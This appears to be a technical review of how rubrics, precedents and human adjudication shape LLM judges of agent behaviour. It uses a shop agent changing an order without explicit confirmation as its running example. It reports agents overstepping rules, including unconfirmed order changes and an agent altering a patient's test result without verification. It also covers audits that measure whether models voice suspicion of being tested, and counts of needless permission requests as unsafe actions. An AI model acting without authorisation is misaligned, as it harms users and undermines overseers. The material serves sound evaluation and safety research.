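Judges from different companies can make the same mistake because they follow the same instructions. Improving the rubric, the written criteria a judge applies, is therefore useful, since one edit reaches every judge on a panel. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade law exams, concludes that writing a rubric for the specific task improves LLM judges' agreement with human graders more than any other design choice. Verma and colleagues also found gains of up to 6.5 points from structured rubrics.

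A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, cites an experiment in which model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of judges from 55.6% to 42.9%.

### A rubric for the order-change rule

The rule "do not change an order without the customer's explicit confirmation" combines several conditions. A rubric turns each one into a question and specifies the evidence needed to answer it.

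| | Question | What counts as "yes" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the agent change the order? | The system accepted a new item, price, delivery date or address, or a cancellation | Calls to the order system and their results |
| 2 | Did the agent first state the terms? | The customer had the new item, price and date before the change | The agent's earlier messages |
| 3 | Did the customer confirm? | A reply that accepts the change, sent after the terms and before the change | The customer's messages in that interval |
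| 4 | Did the change match the terms? | The same item, price and date | The call, compared with the offer |
| 5 | Could this person confirm? | The writer placed the order or has the buyer's permission | Account records |

If the answer to question 1 is no, there is no violation. If the log doesn't show whether the order changed, the verdict is undecidable. For each change, the judge gives questions 2 to 5 a value v of 1 for yes, 0 for no and ½ for missing evidence. The lowest value decides:

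c = min(v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅)

A c of 1 means no violation, 0 means a violation and ½ means undecidable. In a run with several changes, the lowest c is the verdict. One clear "no" is therefore enough for a violation, even if other evidence is missing. For example, if nobody confirmed the change, it doesn't matter who was writing.

A program can answer question 1 and most of question 4, and the Claw-Eval results suggest it should. Questions 2 and 3 need someone to read the conversation.

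In the kettle case, the answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 are yes. If the account records also show that the buyer was writing, the verdict depends on question 3, and rewording one clause of that question's definition reverses the verdict.

| Definition of a confirmation | Does "Thursday is fine" qualify? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that accepts the change, *including one that accepts a stated term and objects to none* | Yes | No violation |
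| A reply that accepts the change, *but only if it says yes to the change itself* | No | Violation |

Neither clause appears in the shop's rule, so whoever writes the rubric decides what "explicit" means. Writing the definition down lets the shop read and correct it.

Rewording a rubric can also change verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which safety judges' verdicts shifted after minor changes to the rubric's wording. In another study, natural-looking edits lowered judges' accuracy on a chosen topic by up to 27.9% while their benchmark results held steady. After editing a rubric, an evaluator should retest it on cases that the edited clause affects, because a drop in accuracy on those cases may not show up in an overall score.

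Negation in a criterion is a particular risk because many behavioural constraints are prohibitions. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested a criterion that a medical reply meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku correctly explained that the reply did not meet the criterion, but gave the verdict "met". Luna gave only a score, so the cause of its error is unknown. The order-change rubric reduces this risk by having the grading model answer "did the customer confirm?" and a program convert the answer into a verdict.

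### One criterion at a time

If a judge answers all five questions together, one answer may influence another. For example, if the agent was rude, the judge might be less likely to accept "Thursday is fine" as a confirmation. Researchers who study human raters call this a halo effect. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that calls the judge separately for each criterion in order to reduce this effect.

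Recording a verdict for each criterion also shows failures that a judge's overall accuracy can hide. In one test on chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 81.0% of 819 decisions. But on one criterion, which gave credit for a partial explanation, it matched them on only 15.6% of 32 answers, mostly because it awarded credit that they had withheld.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges on conversations with agents. The conversations are generated with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools while another model responds. Petri's default judge scores each transcript on about forty dimensions in a single call. The other judge uses the same rubric text but scores one dimension per call.

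The judges rated how clearly the audited model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, on a scale of 1 to 10. One team member rated 65 transcripts on the same scale.

| Judge | Dimensions per call | Spearman correlation with the human | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | About forty | 0.76 | 1.97 | −1.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | One | 0.82 | 1.60 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | About forty | 0.16 | 3.08 | −2.80 |
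| GPT-5.4 | One | 0.25 | 2.80 | −1.94 |

For Opus 5, the small rise in correlation could be due to chance, since there were so few transcripts. The change in bias is more convincing, because the full judge scored a whole point too low on average, while the single-dimension judge was nearly unbiased. The choice of model mattered much more than the number of dimensions, and GPT-5.4 was a poor judge in both setups.

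The human ratings were not fully independent. The rater saw the judges' scores and explanations, but not their names, and rated only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged. The test therefore provides little evidence about suspicion that every judge missed.

Ahlqvist and colleagues chose single-dimension judging for this measure and for a second, whether an audit stayed on its assigned topic. They had no human labels for the second, so they assumed the advantage would carry over. They kept the full judge for an overall score of how concerning the model's behaviour was, because that score summarises the other dimensions, which have to be judged together.

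### Judging the whole rubric at once

Judging a whole rubric in one call costs less than judging each criterion separately, and it may not reduce accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three LLM judges both ways on 5,003 text-criterion pairs. The texts included essays, chatbot replies and dialogues, but no agent trajectories. Using one call cut the cost by about 45% for the OpenAI and Google judges and 18% for the DeepSeek judge.

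The study's main purpose was to compare these judges with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One of them, Jev, cost about six cents for the whole job. Compared with LLM judges that took one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly more accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons and less accurate in 4. When the same judges read whole rubrics, Jev was more accurate in 4 and less accurate in 3. The other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, was more accurate in 8 and less accurate in 5 against the judges taking one criterion at a time, and more accurate in 8 and less accurate in 6 against those reading whole rubrics. Since the decision models' verdicts were the same in both sets of comparisons, reading whole rubrics instead of single criteria probably made little difference to the LLM judges' overall accuracy.

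The judges shared errors whether they took one criterion per call or read the whole rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the 84 wrong answers in which Jev had been most confident. LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time with one criterion per call and 96.8% with the whole rubric. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

One possible explanation is that the rubrics left out conventions that the human raters followed. On a panel of learners' essays, people put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while no LLM judge put more than 4.2% there. Splitting a rubric into separate calls won't help if the rubric doesn't say what deserves a 4. Rao and Callison-Burch describe this account as exploratory, and it fits the Decider poorly, because the Decider used the same criteria and matched the essay labels about as often as individual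 raters matched one another.

The argument for holistic judging is stronger when the fault is an omission. Chen and colleagues cite Zhang's (2026) *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* for the finding that a detailed holistic rubric can beat a judge that breaks the material into small claims. Zhang gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference fully supported, partly supported or did not support the candidate. An incomplete answer counted as partly supported. In one set of 200 questions, half of the candidates were copies of the reference and the rest contained only half of its answers.

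The table shows how often each judge recognised the incomplete answers. Every method used a single call.

| Judge | Lists the candidate's claims | Uses a holistic rubric | Lists the reference's claims | Lists both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% | 52.0% |

The holistic rubric beat the judge that went through the candidate's claims, because going through those claims does not check for anything the answer omits. Going through the reference's claims worked better than both, but used 28–29% more tokens than the holistic rubric. These results favour listing what an answer should contain and checking for each item.

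The same reasoning probably applies to agents, with the specification as the reference and the trajectory as the candidate. A judge that reviews each action in turn has no action to assess for a missing confirmation or for the unfulfilled obligations that Feng and colleagues describe. Questions 2 and 3 of the order-change rubric avoid this by having the judge check whether a required event took place.

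Listing requirements can also make a judge too strict. Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting down the reference answers, so checking for the reference's claims nearly repeats the test that produced the labels. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand, nine that had counted as incomplete seemed good enough. Under the new labels, the method that had done best came last for every judge, though only by a few answers. A rubric should therefore list only the steps that the rule requires.

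### Raising agreement between judges

When judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim tested whether one can repair a rubric from such disagreements alone, without collecting human labels. Their procedure works as follows:

1. A model splits each rubric into small criteria, 75 in total across three datasets.
2. Five judges mark every criterion as pass, fail or not applicable on a development sample, and explain their answers.
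3. A program ranks the criteria by how often pairs of judges disagree, and selects up to five per rubric but never more than half.
4. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrites each selected criterion once after seeing the disputed cases and the judges' explanations. It adds up to two pairs of examples if the judges agreed unanimously on suitable ones.

The editor also tried to hand criteria over to simple programs, but found none that the four available programs could decide. These programs looked for surface faults such as repeated phrases. Programs could decide more of the criteria in a rubric for agents, since tool calls leave exact records.

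The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. As a control, the editor also rewrote an equal number of criteria that the program had not selected. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation and used human labels only to measure the results.

Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters, measures agreement among the judges. Rank correlation measures agreement with people for the summaries and dialogues, and macro-F1 measures it for the medical replies. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

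| Material | Change in agreement among judges | The same, compared with the control | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical replies | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Dialogues | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On the news summaries, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Editing other criteria instead produced almost none of this gain, so disagreement identified clauses that the judges read differently. But the judges' agreement with the human experts did not improve. The interval is consistent with a small improvement but makes a large one unlikely.

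The other two datasets showed no clear effect. Agreement among judges on the dialogues rose by less than 0.05, which Han and Kim set as the smallest meaningful change. The fall in agreement with people on the medical replies was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for testing nine comparisons. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower with the rubrics that had edits to disputed criteria than with the control rubrics, though each difference could be due to chance.

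For example, suppose three of five judges in the kettle case clear the agent and two flag it. An editor model responds to the split by adding to the rubric that accepting any stated term counts as confirmation. All five judges now clear the run, so agreement is perfect. But if the shop wanted a plain yes, the two judges who flagged the run were right, and the edit made them wrong. It also removed the split vote that might have prompted someone to look at the case.

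Anyone who tunes a rubric until the judges agree runs this risk. Disagreement can show which clause is unclear, but the judges' answers contain no information about what the rule's author meant. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find the clause, then consulting human labels or the original instructions to decide how to rewrite it, which in the kettle case means asking the shop.

Three of the experiment's five judges were Claude models, as was the editor. The experiment also used written answers, and the numbers might be different for agent trajectories. Even then, a model that edits a rule without consulting the rule's author would still have to guess at the missing information.

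### Judging by precedent

If an evaluator settled each new dispute by adding a clause, the rubric would keep growing. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which representative examples improved agreement between people and LLM judges, while too much complexity reduced it. They also cite a proof that, for any fixed and finite list of criteria, the resulting scores fail to track some standard of quality at all. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that a rubric for a single rule must fail.

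As an alternative, an LLM judge can work from past decisions. AgentAuditor, which Hanjun Luo and colleagues published in 2025, stores labelled agent interactions. For each one, a model records features such as the scenario, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour, and writes out the reasoning behind the label. When a new case arrives, the system shows the judge the most similar stored cases with their reasoning. The judge needs no training. Luo and colleagues report that this improved the LLM judges they tested and brought the best results to the level of human reviewers.

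A set of example cases for the shop might include one in which a customer wrote "great, do that one" and another in which a customer wrote "OK, let me think". Such cases show what the shop accepts without a definition that covers every possible reply.

The judge then depends on the stored cases. A mislabelled case can lead to wrong verdicts on every new case that resembles it, and if the shop changes its policy, someone has to find and relabel the affected cases. Retrieval can also pick the wrong precedent, because similarity in topic is easier to detect than similarity in the detail that decides the verdict. A run about exchanging a kettle in which the customer says "yes, please switch it" closely resembles the disputed one, but it doesn't settle whether "Thursday is fine" is enough. If no stored case covers that point, the judge has to rely on its own understanding.

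Even correct examples can mislead a judge. In the chemistry test, Rao and Callison-Burch added five graded answers to the judge's instructions, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The change corrected 54 decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong. The examples were not tailored to the answer being judged, so retrieving relevant examples for each answer might work better.

Precedents also reflect how strict their labellers were. Luo and colleagues accounted for this in ASSEBench, their test set of 2,293 interactions, by using separate strict and lenient standards for ambiguous risks. A deployer would have to choose one standard before filling the store, or the judge could receive contradictory precedents.

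### Weights and vetoes

Many rubrics add up points instead of taking the lowest answer. Autorubric gives each criterion a weight w and computes

score = (sum of v × w) / (sum of the positive weights)

and then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose questions 2 to 5 of the order-change rubric have weights of 2, 3, 2 and 3. A run that satisfies everything except the customer's confirmation scores 7/10, or 0.7. If the pass mark is 0.7, it passes even though the agent broke the rule.

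A veto prevents this because one failed criterion decides the verdict, as with the minimum in the order-change rubric. Autorubric's negative weights can have the same effect, because a penalty as large as all the positive weights combined always brings the score to zero. Weights suit qualities that can compensate for each other, such as brevity and detail, but they work poorly for behavioural constraints, since stating the price clearly does not make up for ignoring the customer's answer.

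But each question with a veto adds another chance of a false alarm, as each step of a run does. If a judge wrongly answered "no" to each of the four questions in 5% of compliant cases, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 19% of compliant runs (1 − 0.95⁴). So only conditions that the rule imposes should have a veto.

Heavily weighted criteria also need reliable judgments, which their importance does not guarantee. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash assess reports by three AI research agents against 931 weighted criteria.

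| Weight of the criterion | Agreement between the two judges | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| 2 (supporting point) | 80.9% | 0.57 |
| 3 (core finding) | 80.8% | 0.53 |

The two LLM judges agreed least on minor points, but no better on core findings than on supporting ones. For the highest-scoring agent, kappa on core findings was only 0.31. These figures measure agreement between the judges, so they don't show which judge was right.

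Adding up points also causes problems when criteria depend on each other. Chen and colleagues describe research showing that a plain weighted sum can give credit for a step whose precondition failed. For example, a judge might answer yes to question 4 because the customer got the red kettle they had asked about, even if the agent never stated any terms.

A rubric can also deduct points twice for the same mistake. Nagl notes that German examination law forbids this when a later error only follows from an earlier one. If the agent quoted £38 for the £41 kettle, it could lose points once for stating the wrong terms and again because the change did not match them. Asking question 4 only if the answer to question 2 is yes avoids both problems. Under a veto, double counting makes no difference, since one failure is enough to fail the agent.

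### Allowing the judge to abstain

A judge that must answer yes or no has to guess when the evidence is missing. Autorubric lets it answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the evaluator chooses how to score that answer. Suppose the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 are yes but nothing shows whether the person writing had placed the order. With the same weights and a pass mark of 0.8, whether the result is a pass or a fail depends on how the evaluator scores the "cannot assess" answer.

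| Treatment of the missing answer | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the question out | 7/7 = 1.00 | Pass |
| Give half credit | 8.5/10 = 0.85 | Pass |
| Give no credit | 7/10 = 0.70 | Fail |
| Take the lowest answer | ½ | Undecidable, so a person looks into it |

When the log doesn't contain enough to answer a rubric question, leaving the question out rewards poor records, because an agent that logs less faces fewer questions. Giving no credit counts the gap in the log as a failure by the agent. Marking the question undecidable keeps the gap visible, but someone has to resolve it. Evaluators should report how often the judge abstains, just as they should report contested cases that a study leaves out.

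The rubric should also state when the judge may abstain. "Insufficient evidence" is the right answer when nobody recorded who placed the order, but not for "Thursday is fine", where the whole conversation is available and the doubt is about the rule. A separate answer such as "the rule is unclear" would send that case to the person who can rewrite the rule. Without such a category, the judge has to put the case in one that doesn't fit, and this gap has also appeared in live use.

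## Studies of disagreement among reviewers and how it is settled

When a rubric leaves a question open, evaluators usually ask people to decide. A human label may be one person's opinion, the majority view of three people or the outcome of a long discussion. If a dataset records only the final label, its users cannot tell whether the reviewers of a run agreed or were split.

### How people arrive at a label

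In human adjudication, people label trajectories and settle their disagreements. In the full procedure, several people label the same trajectory independently, without seeing anything that might sway them. They then resolve any disagreements through discussion, or another reviewer decides, and someone records the final label.

Having several people label the same work independently shows how often competent people differ. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge and colleagues, 2024), an early study of judges for agents, experts assessed the work of coding agents separately before discussing their differences. Agreement before discussion doesn't prove that a label is right, since two people can overlook the same step, and it may also depend on training. In *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), annotators settled on a common understanding of the rubric before they started. Such briefings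 make labels more consistent, but they can create unwritten conventions that an LLM judge has no access to.

Blinding prevents other people's answers from influencing reviewers. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two experts classify actions proposed by phone-operating agents. The experts saw the user's instruction, the history, the screen and the authorisation rule. They did not see which model had proposed the action, the benchmark's label, the automatic score or each other's verdicts. When the team built the benchmark, however, reviewers checked its labels one after another and could see the first label.

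Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) inadvertently show in *ATBench* that checking a visible label is easier than choosing one. Their benchmark has 1,000 synthetic agent trajectories, which a program generated along with labels for how each unsafe agent failed. Two reviewers independently checked every trajectory and its labels, and a third settled disputes. The reviewers changed 67 of roughly 500 failure labels, or 13%. In a separate study, three people chose their own labels for 50 of the unsafe trajectories, and their choices differed from the reviewed labels 33% of the time. This is probably because several labels can be defensible for the same trajectory. A reviewer who sees one of them has no reason to change it, so the final label mostly reflects the program's original choice.

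Discussion can correct an oversight, because one reviewer can point out a step that the other missed. It can also end because the less confident reviewer gives way, and the final label doesn't show which of the two happened. A third reviewer avoids this problem but turns the label into a vote. Suppose a share p of all competent reviewers would flag a run. If two reviewers label it and a third breaks any tie, the probability that the final label is "violation" is

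p² + 2p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If 60% of reviewers would give a run a particular label, the majority vote of three randomly chosen reviewers will match that label about 65% of the time, so a different panel would often give the run the opposite label. An LLM judge that always sided with the 60% would be marked wrong on about 35% of such runs.

Shang and colleagues stored each annotator's label separately from the final label and did not change it afterwards to match. Anyone using their data can therefore see which cases the annotators disagreed on and check whether a judge's errors fall on those same cases.

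### How often people agree about what an agent did

AURA-Eval cuts a recorded agent run at a risky moment and asks a model for its next thought and action. Three people from a pool of six labelled each sampled response for whether the action was safe, what kind of response it was (for example carrying out the request, asking for confirmation or refusing), or how far the model's reasoning recognised the risk. In the phone study, experts also judged a single next action at a risky moment, such as when a payment page appears after the user has asked for a song. They classed each action as safe, unsafe or neither, where "neither" means the agent did nothing relevant.

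| What people decided | Labelled items | Agreement between pairs | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the action safe? (Shang and colleagues) | 84 | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Which of six kinds of response is it? (Shang and colleagues) | 77 | 78.4% | 0.73 |
| How far did the reasoning recognise the risk, on four levels? (Shang and colleagues) | 82 | 63.8% | 0.51 |
| Safe, unsafe or neither, representative actions (Tang and colleagues) | 158 | 86.1% | 0.78 |
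| Safe, unsafe or neither, borderline actions (Tang and colleagues) | 40 | 85.0% | 0.75 |

The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha for the first study and Cohen's kappa for the second.

People agreed well on whether an action was safe and much less on what the model had recognised. Similarly, ATBench's three annotators matched the audited labels 84.7% of the time on the resulting harm and on where the risk came from, but only 67.3% on how the agent failed. These figures measure agreement with the audited labels, not between annotators, so they are not directly comparable with the table.

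One reason is that the 14 failure categories overlap. In one trajectory, the agent changes a patient's test result to positive without the required verification. ATBench labels this "procedural deviation or inaction", but its category for unconfirmed or over-privileged actions also seems to fit. Statistics on *why* agents break rules therefore tend to rest on less reliable labels than statistics on *whether* they do.

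The two experts in the phone study agreed almost as often on borderline actions as on representative ones. But with only 40 borderline actions, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.57 to 0.91, so the experts may find such cases considerably harder.

Shang and colleagues deliberately sampled cases on which LLM judges had split, which probably lowered agreement among people. They also dropped 8 of the 251 sampled items, which probably raised it. Four were dropped because the scenario contained no clear request, and four because several labels were defensible. Seven of the eight concerned the kind of response, and counting those seven as complete disagreement would lower agreement on that question from 78.4% to 71.9%.

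In both studies, reviewers judged single actions, so they did not have to find the relevant step in a long log. Studies of whole runs report similar agreement on whether an agent completed its task. For example, agreement was 88.4% among the students who labelled phone trajectories for MobileJudgeBench. Reviewers may find it harder to agree on whether an agent followed its rules, since the five reviewers in ScopeBench split on 32 of 100 trajectories.

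These levels of agreement are a fairer standard for LLM judges than perfect agreement. On the safety question, the majority verdict of five LLM judges matched the final human label 78.6% of the time, about ten percentage points below the rate at which two people agreed with each other.

### Reviewing only what a judge flagged

Labelling a full trajectory is slow, so many teams let an LLM judge read everything and ask people to check only its flags. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) built a dataset this way in *Counsel*. Three LLM judges assessed every step of runs by customer-service and data-science agents, looking for errors of any kind. People then reviewed the 1,131 flags and marked 555 as correct, 289 as pointing to a real error but explaining it badly, and 287 as false alarms.

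| Judge | Flags reviewed | Flags that pointed to a real error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 216 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 362 | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 266 | 59% |

Qwen3 has the best precision, but GPT-OSS with high reasoning found 146 more real errors. Both judged the same runs, so Qwen3's recall is about 60% of GPT-OSS's. Neither judge's actual recall is known, because nobody looked for errors in the unflagged steps. GPT-OSS's recall would be 90% if the runs contain 400 errors and 36% if they contain 1,000.

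Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and chose the design to save time. Reviewing flags took about 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory, compared with the two hours they cite for fully annotating one on a well-known coding benchmark. A developer who trained a judge only on labels from these reviews would penalise false alarms but not missed errors, and could end up with a judge that rarely flags anything.

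The design can also bias the labels reviewers give. They read the judge's explanation alongside the trajectory, so they may have accepted a doubtful flag because the explanation was persuasive. They could also see the rest of the run, whereas the judge saw only the run up to the flagged step. Some flags that looked reasonable at the time may therefore count as false alarms because of what the agent did later.

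Three annotators labelled the same 15 trajectories and reached an alpha of 0.78. They agreed about flags someone else had raised, but may not have found the same errors on their own, which is a harder task. Adding a random sample of unflagged runs would help with both problems if reviewers don't know which runs the judge flagged. ScopeBench's expert audit did this.

### Why reviewers disagree

A split vote doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose two reviewers disagree about the kettle run. Their disagreement could have any of three causes:

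- **Oversight.** One reviewer did not notice that the agent had stated the new price at step 3. Pointing to that step should settle the matter.
- **Missing evidence.** One reviewer assumes that the person writing had placed the order, and the other does not. The account records could settle it, if they exist.
- **Different readings of the rule.** Both reviewers accept every fact, but only one thinks that "Thursday is fine" is an explicit confirmation. More careful reading will not help.

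*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* draws a further distinction that helps with disputes about meaning. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker intended, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. In the kettle case, the customer's "Thursday is fine" is ambiguous because it could accept the swap or only the delivery date, while the shop's word "explicit" is vague. Asking the customer would resolve the ambiguity but not the vagueness.

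Adjudicators can often identify the cause of a disagreement by asking each reviewer which steps and which part of the rule led to their verdict. If one reviewer cites a step that the other never mentions, the other probably overlooked it. If both cite the same step and the same words, they probably read the rule differently.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined disagreement among LLM judges in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated requests that force a model to trade one value against another, and collected responses from five OpenAI models. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read OpenAI's published specification and decided whether each response complied.

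Across 5,000 responses, pairs of judges agreed 67.5% to 76.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Strictness does not explain all of the disagreement, because the rates imply that o3 flagged about 19% of the responses that Claude cleared, or about 10% of all responses.

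Zhang and colleagues read the disputes and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification rather than oversight. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. Claude flagged the response on the grounds that the specification requires factual accuracy and the curriculum left out established science. The o3 judge cleared it because nothing in the curriculum was false. In another case, a model gave a simplified, educational example of how banks assess loans. The o3 judge flagged it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude considered it compliant.

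The method of settling disagreements among judges can matter more than their individual error rates. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most from one another, a majority of the judges found fault with all five responses 9.7% of the time. The figure rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to count a response as faulty.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using disagreement between judges to find passages that need clearer definitions or more examples. This is a sensible way to search, but it will also flag passages that are already clear. In AURA-Eval's safety sample, all three people agreed on 70 of the 84 actions, while all five LLM judges agreed on only 38. The people therefore agreed on at least 32 of the 46 actions that split the judges. A judge that misapplies a clear rule can still give a reason that sounds like an interpretation of it.

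LLM judges can also agree on a reading that people reject. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under one OpenAI statement, the assistant should help prevent imminent harm but avoid advice that could cause injury if someone followed it badly, and should give a disclaimer and generic advice instead. LLM judges marked several responses as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR.

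Ahmed and colleagues object that CPR does prevent imminent harm, and that the judges followed the statement's narrow wording instead of its purpose. They blame the statement as much as the judges and call for more precise wording. The judges' reading is defensible, since badly performed CPR can injure someone. A human adjudicator would face the same choice between the rule's wording and its author's presumed intent, so the labelling instructions should state which one labels should follow.

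Both studies judged single responses. In long trajectories, oversight probably causes a larger share of the disputes, simply because there is more to miss.

The phone study shows that verdicts can depend strongly on the authorisation rule. Tang and colleagues classified the same 200 stored outputs from Gemini 3.1 Pro under two rules. The strict rule expects the agent to ask the user whenever it may need further permission, while the looser rule lets it proceed if the original instruction already gives enough permission. The share of unsafe actions rose from 7.5% under the strict rule to 34.0% under the looser one, presumably because needless requests for permission now counted against the agent. At least 53 of the 200 verdicts (26.5%) changed, whereas the two experts disagreed on 14% of verdicts in the study's representative sample.

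### When more than one verdict is defensible

Most procedures for settling disputes assume that each run has one correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that this assumption can lead evaluators to choose the wrong LLM judge. Under the usual method, forced choice, a reviewer who finds two verdicts reasonable still has to pick one. They propose collecting a *response set* instead, in which reviewers mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

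Suppose reviewers label 100 agent runs. Sixty clearly comply with the specification, 20 clearly violate it, and every reviewer considers both verdicts defensible for the other 20. When forced to choose, the reviewers give the agent the benefit of the doubt and label those 20 "no violation".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the 60 compliant runs | 56 | 60 |
| Flags the 20 clear violations | 14 | 20 |
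| Flags the 20 contested runs | 0 | 20 |
| Agreement with the forced labels | 90% | 80% |
| Verdicts within the response sets | 90% | 100% |

Judge A looks better than Judge B under forced choice, although Judge A made ten clear mistakes and Judge B made none. Judge B looks worse only because it resolved the contested cases differently from the reviewers.

Collecting more forced labels does not solve the problem. Guerdan and colleagues model the single labels for a run as

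O = F E θ

θ is the share of reviewers who would accept each set of verdicts after careful thought, E describes their slips, and F describes how reviewers who accept several verdicts choose one. O is the distribution of the single labels they give. Suppose that in one run, half of the reviewers accept only "no violation" and the other half accept both verdicts but choose "no violation" when they must pick one. In a second run, all reviewers accept only "no violation". Both runs receive unanimous "no violation" labels, so we cannot tell the runs apart from the labels.

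Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when reviewers make no mistakes, single labels can reveal how often reviewers find each set of answers defensible (θ) only if the form has a separate option for every possible set. For yes-or-no verdicts, this means adding an option such as "both are defensible" and telling reviewers to choose it whenever it applies.

In simulations, slips by reviewers affected which judge came out best less than the way people resolved forced choices did. This makes sense because slips affect only the human labels, while forced choices affect both people and judges, and the two may resolve them in opposite directions. The number of labels mattered more than either. One label per item with a complete set of options was as useful as three labels per item with an incomplete set.

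Their results on real data are more mixed. They used people's ratings of online comments to compare five models as judges of toxicity. The dataset combines "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so they had to assume how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often the selected judge agreed with people on whether to block a comment.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge selected by forced labels | Judge selected by response sets | Best of the five judges |
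|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

At 30%, forced labels select a judge that performs about a third worse than the best one, close to the 34% gap Guerdan and colleagues report. But at 20% or below, forced labels select the best judge, while the response-set measure, which compares how often people and the judge include each answer, selects a much worse one. The case study shows that forced labels can mislead, but not that they usually do. It also shows why evaluators should ask at least some reviewers for response sets instead of guessing what they would have said.

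The revised version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* has broader evidence, from 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In these tests, the usual approach selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

### Settling a dispute or reporting it

These studies support two responses to a contested case. One is to treat the dispute as a defect in the rule, which the rule's author or another authority should repair. Zhang and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues both lean towards this response. The other, which follows from the work on response sets, is to keep the range of defensible verdicts and report it.

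The case for repairing the rule is that the shop's agent must either change the order or wait, and a rule that permits both verdicts gives it no guidance. The shop wrote the rule and can say what it means, whereas nobody has the final word on whether a comment is toxic. Once the shop decides, reviewers no longer have to argue about later cases of the same kind.

But clearer rules don't remove all disagreement. The experts in the phone study worked from an explicit authorisation rule and still disagreed on about one action in seven. A new clause can also give a bad result in a case its author did not foresee, as the CPR example suggests. And if the evaluator or an LLM clarifies the rule without asking its author, reviewers may agree on the wrong reading.

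Reporting the range avoids false precision. In the example with 100 runs, the violation rate is 20% if the contested runs are compliant and 40% if they are not. Publishing only one figure would hide a choice about how to count the contested runs, which the reviewers thought the rule left open. But a range can also hide poor reviewing. If one reviewer missed a step, the disagreement is not evidence that the rule is unclear, and reporting it as a legitimate difference of opinion would excuse the mistake. Response sets have a similar weakness, because a reviewer can mark both verdicts as defensible to avoid the effort of deciding.

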